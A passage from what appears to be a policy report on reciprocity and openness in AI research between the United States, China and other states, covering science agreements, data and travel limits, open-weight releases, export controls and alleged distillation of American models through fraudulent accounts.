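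Horizon Europe also has a reciprocal arrangement for friendly countries. Countries outside the Union can become associates, which pay into the programme and whose researchers compete for grants on much the same terms as Europeans. New Zealand's agreement, signed in 2023, includes a reciprocity clause that lets organisations in the Union take part in comparable New Zealand programmes, subject to New Zealand's law. To qualify for this kind of association, a country that is neither a neighbour nor a candidate for membership must show scientific capacity and a commitment to open markets, democratic institutions and human rights. Reciprocity therefore applies among partners that are already trusted, which is close to the club of allies that Broadman and colleagues wanted to build on the G7 compact.

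Since May 2024, Canada's federal granting councils have refused to fund work that advances a sensitive technology, including AI, if any researcher on the grant is affiliated with or supported by an organisation on the government's list of about a hundred universities and institutes in China, Russia and Iran. The rule does not cover research that merely uses such a technology, so a biologist who sorts images with existing software has nothing to declare. Only current ties count, so a researcher who leaves a post at a listed organisation becomes eligible. The SAFE Research Act would have counted ties from the previous five years.

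The Canadian rule is the easiest to follow because applicants can find the answer by checking two lists. It is also the crudest because it treats a mathematician and a weapons engineer at the same listed university alike. Under the European recommendation, universities can distinguish between the two, but small ones are poorly placed to make the necessary judgements about foreign armies and intelligence services. Neither policy lets the partner's country earn better treatment by sharing more.

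### The US-China science agreement

The agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed on 31 January 1979 put scientific cooperation between the US and Chinese governments "on the basis of equality, reciprocity, and mutual benefit", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Some 30 agency protocols and 40 sub-agreements followed under it, on subjects from crop pests to nuclear safety.

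American critics came to think that China was not keeping its side of the agreement, and the Congressional Research Service lists their complaints. China reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that the United States had funded. American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement that had brought no commercial benefit to the United States. The same briefing compares 124,350 Chinese graduate students in the United States in 2023 with a reported 469 American students in China. The student imbalance is the weakest of these complaints, since few Americans have wanted to study in China and the figures do not show that China turned them away. The withheld strains and the lost access in Wuhan are much better evidence of a failure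 to reciprocate.

The US-China science and technology agreement lapsed in August 2024 amid concerns that included reciprocity in data exchange, according to The Jakarta Post's *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China* (2024). The two governments signed an amended version on 13 December, backdated to August and lasting five years. According to McKenzie's *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (2024), the State Department said that the new version covered only basic research and added provisions on "data reciprocity".

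The amended US-China science and technology agreement excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. It still covers fields such as weather, oceanography, geology and influenza. It governs only cooperation between the two governments, so a joint project between Stanford and Tsinghua falls outside it whatever the subject. In the debate over AI, the agreement is useful only as a model of how two rivals put reciprocity in writing.

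The commitments in the amended U.S.-China science and technology agreement are modest. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the amended text, which commits each government to "use its best efforts" to let the other side's people and equipment in and out promptly, and to provide access to relevant places, institutions, data and materials. In legal language, "best efforts" means that a government must try. The text also says that neither side "should" arbitrarily detain researchers or bar them from leaving the country, a clause the Americans wanted to protect scholars doing fieldwork in China.

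The commitment on data is firmer. The two sides are to share "complete and timely data" that their joint work needs or produces, and an annex covers formats and data management plans, though CSIS describes the annex as optional for agencies. American officials told VOA (*US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*) that the State Department and then a wider group led by the White House would vet each proposed project. A breach would trigger a dispute procedure, and either government could cancel a project over a "bad faith action". The power to cancel is a limited form of specific reciprocity, since a side that stops receiving data can end the project.

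A general clause weakens these provisions by making cooperation "subject to the laws and regulations in each country", according to *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a commentary published on China IPR, a blog about Chinese intellectual property law. Those laws include China's Data Security Law of 2021, and the academic database CNKI cited rules of this type when it cut off foreign universities. A Chinese agency that declines to send data abroad because the law forbids it could therefore argue that it has complied with the agreement.

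The older agreement had a similar problem. It called for the two sides to share the rights to joint inventions, but a Chinese regulation on technology imports gave the rights to improvements to whoever made them, which for work done in China generally meant the Chinese side. According to China IPR, the science ministry, which had negotiated the agreement, could not overrule a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet. China changed the regulation in 2019, after the United States brought a case at the World Trade Organization. A science ministry's promise of equal treatment therefore depends on its authority over the officials who would have to carry it out.

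### The strong reading and "smart openness"

Some supporters of the agreement say it requires much more. Simon and Wagner (2025) make this case in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a paper for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in American foreign policy. They write that the 2024 text turned reciprocity from an assumed norm into a requirement, and that American researchers must receive guaranteed and documented access to Chinese facilities, datasets, field sites and archives, in proportion to what Chinese researchers receive in the United States.

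The clause on access does not support that, because it promises only best efforts and contains no proportion to measure. Simon and Wagner's claim that the agreement provides for binding dispute resolution is also stronger than the words they quote, which refer to a mechanism "to resolve implementation concerns" that direct talks have not settled. They acknowledge that the text is "relatively brief and conceptual", and that they rely partly on one author's understanding of what worried the negotiators. They may be right about what the American side wanted.

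Their "smart openness" proposal does not depend on the strong reading. It would extend the agreement's principles to universities and other bodies that the agreement does not bind, and would make reciprocity a condition of each project ("no reciprocity, no project"). The partners would define access in measurable terms at the outset, such as days on site, hours on an instrument, dataset size and amount of administrative help. Before work began, they would also record the project, its funders, its investigators and its data arrangements in a shared, secure database.

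To manage risk, Simon and Wagner would also sort research into red, amber and green lists. Hypersonic weapons and advanced cryptography might be red, and seismology green. AI would appear on all three lists, since research on AI ethics could be green, general optimisation algorithms amber, and software for military targeting red. The language-model project in the example above would probably be amber, so it could go ahead with heightened safeguards, and each side would have to deliver the access it had promised.

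Simon and Wagner's plan has advantages over present practice. It applies to joint projects, which can exclude people because they have named members. The requirement would come from a formal agreement, so individual scientists would not have to confront a Chinese ministry alone. Chinese partners who shared more would also be treated better than those who shared less, which does not happen now.

Reciprocity is hard to measure in machine learning. Partners who share a telescope or a seismic station can count days on site and hours on the instrument. In machine learning, a small, carefully checked dataset can be worth more than a vast one collected from the web, and an afternoon with the engineer who trained a model may be worth more than either. Even when people agree on what the two sides exchanged, they can disagree about whether it was fair. American and Chinese officials praised a ten-year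 joint research centre on clean energy as a success, but some American firms complained that it had helped Chinese competitors in electric vehicles.

Simon and Wagner's case for cooperation is also in tension with a strict reciprocity rule. They defend cooperation largely because China is now a scientific leader, and because American researchers who work with Chinese colleagues can see new developments coming. Americans still get that benefit when the exchange is unequal. If an American team gives ten units of access and receives six, ending the project keeps the ten but loses the six, along with the view of Chinese work that Simon and Wagner value most. A strict rule makes sense only if the threat of ending projects persuades the Chinese side to give more, or if the team can use its time better elsewhere.

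### What has happened since December 2024

There is little evidence that the reciprocity clauses have been used. China IPR noted press reports in spring 2025 suggesting that the State Department would close the office that handles science agreements. Later that year, CSIS found that cooperation between the two governments remained "highly constrained". It also cited guidance that barred recipients of National Institutes of Health grants from passing any of the money to foreign collaborators. Without joint projects, agencies have no data to exchange and no disputes to settle.

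When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The science agreement is not among the eight items. The list mentions reciprocity twice, once as a basis for the relationship in general and once for an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Tariff cuts can be measured in a common unit, so each side can check that it received as much as it gave. Neither government has attempted a comparable arrangement for laboratories.

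### Indonesia's influenza samples

A dispute over influenza viruses shows that states can negotiate reciprocity in research when a supplier holds something the others need. For decades, national laboratories had sent the viruses to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which shared them with vaccine makers in a system of diffuse reciprocity.

Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more people there than in almost any other country. The government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without permission. Siti Fadilah Supari, the health minister, argued that poor countries gave away viruses and then could not afford the vaccines. Health officials elsewhere replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because nobody could track changes in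 the virus without examining it.

The dispute took four years to settle. In May 2011 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which puts the sharing of viruses and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". A company that wants virus samples from the network signs a contract and chooses its commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine output to the WHO or reserving 10% at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay annual contributions, which together cover half of its running costs.

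This is specific reciprocity between very different goods. The framework's negotiators made it workable by setting standard terms in advance for every company, wherever it was based, so nobody had to calculate how many doses a virus is worth. The framework didn't require any country to open its laboratories in return for another country doing the same, and it didn't put any country on a list.

Indonesia had leverage because laboratories could not study the virus without receiving samples. But the framework's contracts cover physical material, and scientists have since learned to rebuild influenza viruses from their genetic sequences, which anyone can send by email. A company that works from a published sequence may never need to sign a contract. GISAID, a sequence database launched in 2008 partly in response to the same dispute, requires researchers to identify themselves before they can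 see the data. They must also agree to credit the laboratories that supplied it and to try to collaborate with them.

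## Who is open to whom in AI at the end of 2026?

To apply specific reciprocity, a government has to know which side gives less. In AI, China restricts data and travel more than the United States does, but the strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese. American supporters of reciprocity often assume that the West is open and China is closed, which is about half right for AI.

| Channel | What China lets out | What the United States lets out |
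|---|---|---|
| Papers | Most journals; detailed methods from several leading developers | University research; little on how companies train their best models |
| Code | Often some code with the weights, seldom the full training code | Many basic tools, but not the training code of the best models |
| Weights | Many of the strongest models | Mostly smaller or weaker models |
| Hosted access | Open to most foreign customers | Sold widely abroad, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve China |
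| Data | Law limits exports; some academic databases closed to foreigners in 2023 | Mostly open; some health and genetic data closed to China and five other countries |
| People | Leading AI staff need approval to travel | Staff travel freely; foreigners face tighter visas and screening |

### Databases and data law

In June 2022 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced a security review of the academic database CNKI. It cited the personal information and sensitive material on scientific achievements in CNKI, according to *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*, an essay from the American research group Ithaka S+R. Rules on sending data abroad took full effect that September, and the cut in foreign access followed in spring 2023.

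The suspension was supposed to be temporary, and it is not clear how much access CNKI has since restored. Foreign AI researchers probably lost less than other scholars, because Chinese AI laboratories publish much of their best work in English at international conferences. Historians, economists and analysts of the Chinese state depended far more on CNKI's dissertations and statistics.

Some of the closure may have been a reaction to how foreigners used the data. In Time in 2023, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that press coverage linked some of the lost access to think-tank reports. Those reports found, among other things, that the Chinese military hoped to obtain American-designed chips.

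China has since relaxed its data rules somewhat. In March 2024 the regulator stopped applying its export procedures to data from academic cooperation, as long as the data contain no personal information and no "important data", a category for material that could harm national security or the public interest if it leaked. Photographs of road signs would probably be exempt, but hospital records probably would not.

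The United States also restricts data, but it names the countries it excludes, whereas CNKI shut out historians in Nairobi as well as analysts in Washington. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled repositories, which hold genetic and health data from research volunteers. A Justice Department rule that took effect the same month limits transfers of bulk sensitive personal data to the same six countries.

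### People and companies

China's travel curbs on AI staff, which Bloomberg Law reported in May, have no close American equivalent. An engineer at a private American AI company can fly to a conference in Beijing without government permission. The United States instead controls foreign access to its research, through visas, licences for foreign staff and conditions on grants. Both kinds of control limit the spread of know-how. A researcher in Shanghai who wants to spend a year at Stanford may need permission from both governments.

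Foreign scientists also get less access in China than Chinese scientists have had abroad, according to the Quincy Institute's *China’s Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation*, which otherwise argues for more engagement. The report finds the largest gaps in social science, health data, geospatial information and work related to national security. Machine learning is not on that list, though a project on medical scans or satellite images would face the same limits.

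Beijing has tried to keep a company's technology even after the company moved abroad. Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it at the end of that year, but in April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered the companies to unwind the purchase. American officials similarly claimed authority in 2025 over weights trained abroad on American-controlled chips. They can also block foreign takeovers, but only of businesses that operate in the United States.

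An acquisition gives the buyer people, code and unpublished methods together, which can be worth more than any number of published papers. The order therefore probably hurt Meta more than a refusal to share any single item would have.

### The draft export list

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only under restrictions. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the July 2025 edition, lists far more restricted technologies than prohibited ones. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of them concerning AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine.

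China would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, central government business or critical information systems. The restrictions would include the design of AI chips with stacked components. Zhao Qiuyan, an industry researcher, told the paper that "core" large models fall under the ban and "important" ones under the restrictions.

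The exemptions are broad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not when foreigners use a model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would also be exempt. The commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the ministries issue final rules, exporters have to register certain transfers.

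China's exemption for public work resembles the American one but may be narrower. American developers generally need no permission to publish, whereas the Chinese exemption covers technology *already* in the public domain. The ministry also offers simpler licences for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might need a licence before first releasing a model that contains restricted technology. Officials could then stop a release before anyone had a copy. Much depends on how the ministries word the final rules.

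A ministry spokesperson called the revision routine and said it did not target any country. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, gave the Global Times a justification closer to reciprocity. Cui said that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology, and that the catalogue would help prevent advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. American officials make much the same complaint about China.

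### What Chinese developers release

China is clearly more open than the United States with model weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the full weights on 27 July. Alibaba also released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. With 2.8 trillion and 2.4 trillion parameters respectively, these were the most powerful open-weight models to date, according to *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Fortune (2026) reported in June that DeepSeek's V4, another Chinese open model, performed about as well as models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February and March. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the leaders.

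Foreigners use Chinese open models on a large scale. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, report that downloads of these models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. China's leading laboratories have also, with some exceptions, published details of how their models work, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from USCC, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China. DeepSeek's account of how it trained its R1 model appeared in the journal *Nature*.

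Not every Chinese company releases its model weights. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has changed its policy more than once. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute there in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who cared more about revenue from paid access. Alibaba then withheld the weights of the strongest version of Qwen 3.6. With Qwen 3.8, it resumed releasing weights for its "Max" models and asked outside companies that host them to share the revenue.

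Open weights are also not usable by everyone. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so a university in a poor country may be free to download it but unable to run it. An engineer at the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing such weights changed little for Chinese security, because only the United States had enough computing power to use them and it already had stronger models.

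The developers also rarely release their training data or full training code. James Landay, who directs the Stanford institute, calls this "open distribution" and says that neither American nor Chinese laboratories go further. Outsiders can run the model, but they cannot trace its behaviour to the training data or repeat the training.

China's researchers also publish almost twice as many fully open-access articles as they did five years ago, and almost 40% of the citations to those published in 2022 come from abroad. These figures cover all sciences, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular.

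China's official statements in favour of openness are a poor guide to its practice. The Quincy Institute points out that the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 promised a "more open, inclusive, mutually beneficial" strategy for scientific cooperation, and that the plan for 2026 to 2030 also has a section on open cooperation. The Chinese academic database CNKI cut off foreign readers midway through the earlier plan. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and then that they should "ensure security and controllability".

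### What American laboratories keep

American companies have become less open about their AI research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Landay notes that nearly every major advance in model design since then has also come from published research. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving the model's size, training data, training method and computing power out of the technical report. Anthropic said the same year that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up AI progress.

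The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had followed with a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI and had made it harder to get approval to publish. Hassabis had complained about freeloaders two years earlier, but the embargo applies to all readers.

These laboratories still publish a good deal about safety. Their reports on new models describe at length how the models behaved in tests for dangerous abilities or deception, but include very little about how to build them. Chinese developers have generally published less about such tests.

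American companies and institutes have also released open models. Meta's Llama models were the best known for several years. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and Google offers the Gemma family of small models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, goes further than almost any Chinese developer by releasing the training data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, therefore exaggerates slightly in writing that American companies keep even their trailing models closed, though this is true of the main commercial products of OpenAI and Anthropic.

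The same two companies do not offer hosted access to their models in China, and Fortune notes that the restriction includes Hong Kong, which lies outside Beijing's internet controls. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries such as China. On the mainland, Beijing's censorship would keep most people from using ChatGPT even if OpenAI lifted its block. Chinese developers do not generally refuse American customers, and the October draft would not affect that kind of access.

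In June 2026, an American government order briefly cut off every customer of Anthropic's newest models. This made foreign users less confident that they could rely on access to models hosted by American companies. The damage to their trust will be difficult to repair, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Z.ai released a large open model the day after the cut-off.

American companies mostly decide for themselves what to release. No law made OpenAI withhold the details of GPT-4 or made Meta publish Llama. Chinese companies also decide whether to release their weights, but the state directly restricts databases and travel and could stop a release. An agreement between the two governments would therefore be lopsided. Beijing could promise to reopen the CNKI database and let engineers travel, while Washington could promise visas and grants but would need a new law compelling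 publication before it could promise OpenAI's methods.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Iran and North Korea fit the argument about China poorly, because none of them is a leading producer of AI and other governments have already cut many of their scientific ties. Russia comes closest to China's pattern. Its two main developers, Sber and Yandex, have released weights for some models, while its courts have jailed hypersonics physicists for treason after they shared research abroad that colleagues said was not secret. Iran's scientists publish widely in international journals, and many of the barriers they face come from American sanctions, which at one point led the code-sharing site GitHub to restrict users in Iran. North Korea is the most closed in every channel. Its researchers publish few AI papers, often with Chinese co-authors, and few North Koreans can use the internet. Reciprocal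 access would mean something different for each country, and North Korea would have very little to offer in return.

### Will China's strongest models stay open?

The balance between the two countries depends heavily on model weights, so it would change if Beijing stopped their release. Fedasiuk (2026) forecast that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download, in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, published on 1 October by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

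*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss such limits. The most extreme option was to bar public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. FDD (2026), a hawkish research institute in Washington, wrote that the ministry considered simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring for stronger ones, whether open or closed. It also considered tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. American laboratories have accused Chinese companies of distilling theirs.

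Chinese legal scholars have been working out what such limits might look like. At a meeting that the Supreme People's Court convened in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and come under export controls, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, would bar the release of any weights that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find software vulnerabilities.

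Companies could also close their models without being ordered to. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, doubts in *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* that the state would spend the billions needed to subsidise open models that make no money. Alibaba's brief retreat from openness over Qwen 3.6 is an example of this financial pressure.

Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, thinks Beijing has not decided between openness and control. In Webster's reading, Xi's speech endorsed both, as Chinese policy usually does. Officials could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 and did not, so they evidently judged the risk acceptable. Webster expects them to intervene only when dangers they cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the gains in reputation and business.

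Webster doubts some of the dangers that foreigners expect to worry Beijing. Dissidents with a powerful model would still have to reach the public through platforms that check identities and monitor what people post. Hackers would still need skill and computing power to turn a model into a serious threat. A biological weapon made with an AI model's help could alarm the leadership, but officials might respond by requiring developers to filter training data rather than banning open releases. Because China trails the leaders in AI, Americans will probably meet a new danger first, which gives Beijing time to react.

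Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the political benefits of open models are too valuable to the Communist Party for it to drop the policy of openness, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. There are commercial benefits too. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that a Chinese company has to be open to get into the American market, because customers there will not accept its hosted service.

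Webster's reading fits the October draft somewhat better than Fedasiuk's. The ministries exempted published work and aimed their outright bans at models trained on sensitive state data, which developers were unlikely to publish anyway. But the draft would also let officials restrict a category of "important" models, which they could later widen to include the most capable ones. The two predictions are compatible if Beijing keeps most models open and withholds the strongest.

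The most likely trigger for a change is a model that matches Anthropic's Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations in April. Mark Witzke, of the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that China "may make the same calculation as the US" about such models (Shen, 2026).

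## How much have closed states gained from open AI research?

Closed states have gained from open AI research, and China has probably gained the most, but nobody has measured how much. The gains come from four sources: published papers and code, downloadable weights, training abroad, and extraction by deception. Each needs its own evidence, because fraud against a closed model, for example, is weak evidence that publishing papers was a mistake.

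### The Soviet precedent

American officials once made a similar complaint about the Soviet Union, and it led to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), by a panel under the physicist and former Cornell president Dale Corson. The report quotes the complaint at the start. Frank Carlucci, the deputy defence secretary, had said that scientific exchanges with Moscow "have not been reciprocal" and that the Soviets used them to gather technical information for their military. Lawrence Brady, a senior Commerce Department official, compared Soviet intelligence in the West to a gigantic vacuum cleaner.

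The Corson panel found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, much of it useful to its armed forces. It also found that the Soviet Union had given intelligence assignments to some of the scientists it sent on exchanges, and that some visitors had strayed well outside their agreed subjects. But the panel reported a "strong consensus" that universities and open scientific communication were the source of "very little" of the loss. Espionage, sales of equipment and transfers through third countries accounted for most of it.

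The panel also accepted that more science flowed to the Soviet Union than came back. It thought this was because American science was more advanced, and doubted that the Soviets could gain much direct military benefit from it in the near term. Open contacts also gave Americans access to Soviet work in many important fields and a view of Soviet institutions. The panel worried most about the know-how a foreign scientist gains from working on an American project for a long time.

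The panel's conclusion was a judgement by well-informed people rather than a measurement. Its summary gives no percentages, and a small share of a large loss can still matter. One of the panel's reasons also applies less well to AI. A Soviet engineer who read an American paper on materials needed factories to make use of it, whereas Matt Sheehan has pointed out that machine-learning results are easy to reproduce.

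### Papers and code

Investigators in the House of Representatives have tried to measure the problem by counting joint papers. In September 2024 they found almost 9,000 papers from roughly the previous decade in which researchers with Pentagon or intelligence funding had Chinese co-authors. More than 2,000 of these had co-authors from China's defence research and industrial base. A second count, in September 2025, found about 1,400 Pentagon-backed papers with Chinese partners from the two years to June 2025, and found that more than half involved defence-linked institutions.

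These counts measure contact, which is a poor guide to how much closed states have gained. They cover all of science, not just AI. They do not identify which side supplied the idea, so a paper that rests on a Chinese co-author's insight counts as an American loss. Anyone can also read the finished papers without having co-written them, so a state can gain from research that the counts do not link to it.

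Patents are better evidence of which way knowledge flows, because each one cites earlier inventions. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to pick out AI patents from about 13 million that the two countries had granted, and traced the citations between the countries. Chinese AI inventors relied more on recent American work than Americans did on Chinese work. Americans cited Chinese patents more intensively outside AI's core fields. The researchers found little sign that the two countries' AI work was becoming more separate.

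Fang and colleagues' data end in 2023, before Chinese language models came close to the American ones. Many of the methods behind those models appear in papers but never in patents. Patenting an invention also requires disclosing it, so a company cannot patent an invention and hide it from China.

For language models, the clearest record is in DeepSeek's papers, which cite the sources of its methods. Its V3 model is a transformer, a design from Google. It is also a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, a technique that Google researchers adapted to large language models in 2017. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict several words ahead, an idea that Meta researchers had published. It trained its reasoning model, R1, by rewarding successful attempts, using a simplified version of a reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI had published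 in 2017.

DeepSeek could hardly have built its models without open papers. But every other developer had them too, so the papers cannot explain why DeepSeek did so much better than hundreds of companies in Europe, India and America. The difference must come from something else, such as the firm's engineers, its computing power, its own inventions or the extraction that American officials allege.

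### Open weights

The best-known military use of open American weights is ChatBIT, a model built on Meta's Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters on a paper by the six Chinese researchers who built it, some of them at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They had trained Llama 2 further to gather and process intelligence and answer questions about operations.

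The researchers wrote that ChatBIT beat some models about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or whether anyone was using the system. They had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what they had achieved. Meta had an interest in playing the story down, but Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities either. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

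Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised, but it could do little to enforce the ban. Even so, the army may not have gained much, because Chinese companies had released open models of similar size by the time the ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024, and the researchers could have started from one of those.

China's army now buys Chinese AI models. In July 2026, a tender for a cyber training facility required the supplier to integrate DeepSeek, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS on a House investigation. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. These projects would go ahead unchanged if American companies stopped releasing model weights.

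### Training abroad

The evidence on people is better because researchers' affiliations are on record. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They found career histories for 201. Of those 201, 111 had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year.

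A year later the two researchers repeated the analysis for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, with seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers in China, almost the same result as before. The 80 who had held an American affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them were now in China.

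The 2025 study treats this as two problems for the United States, which trains researchers who then leave and faces a rival that increasingly does not need it. The conclusion about the rival looks safer than the one about researchers leaving. OpenAlex has to infer which papers belong to which person, and many Chinese researchers share a name. The study records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although his known career has been entirely in China. It places other DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and at a drug company. Some of these records probably belong to other people, in which case the study overstates DeepSeek's American ties and perhaps the eminence of the researchers who have them.

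The sample is also a poor measure of America's losses. Because it was drawn from people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, it was bound to include mostly people who had returned to China or never left. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) instead followed people who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of 100 Chinese researchers who were then at American organisations, 87 were still in the United States in 2025 and ten had returned to China, as KrASIA reported. KrASIA also cites a Paulson Institute estimate that 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

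On these figures, the United States has gained more than it has lost from the movement of scientists, because Chinese universities paid for the early training of many who now work for American companies. The figures cover an unusually strong group at one point in time, and the 87 may not all stay. But anyone who wanted to make student visas conditional on an equal exchange would have to count these scientists as a gain to the United States.

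### Extraction by deception

Distillation is an old technique for training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The strong model can also clean training data or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the answers carry some of the strong model's ability, so the weaker model improves faster than it would by itself. Companies routinely distill their own models. Meta emphasized that it had used distillation when it released the weights of its Muse Glimmer model in August.

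Chinese developers are accused of using deception to get outputs from American models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so a Chinese company that wants their outputs in bulk has to hide who it is. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more. On 8 September the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, published an advisory with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that the agencies named six Chinese developers, described distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) as the core of those developers' strategy, and thought Beijing "likely" knew.

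China's embassy had already dismissed the charge as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has described it as a pretext for technology controls. The public evidence comes mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete with the accused and want protection. But these companies can see the accounts and the traffic, and all three reported similar patterns. The basic charge is probably true, but it is much harder to judge how much the accused gained.

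CNAS argues that the gain was large. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. A separate estimate puts the worked examples in R1's training at only 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even split three ways, the exchanges would be larger "by orders of magnitude". Its own numbers give a smaller multiple, since an equal third is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure. That is still a lot of expert text, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of it went into training.

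CNAS also argues that the companies, which are competent and face intense competition, would not have spent so much on extraction unless they benefited from it. This is a fair reason to think they gained something, but it does not show how much, since a company will spend money on a shortcut that saves it only two months.

### Two readings of China's progress

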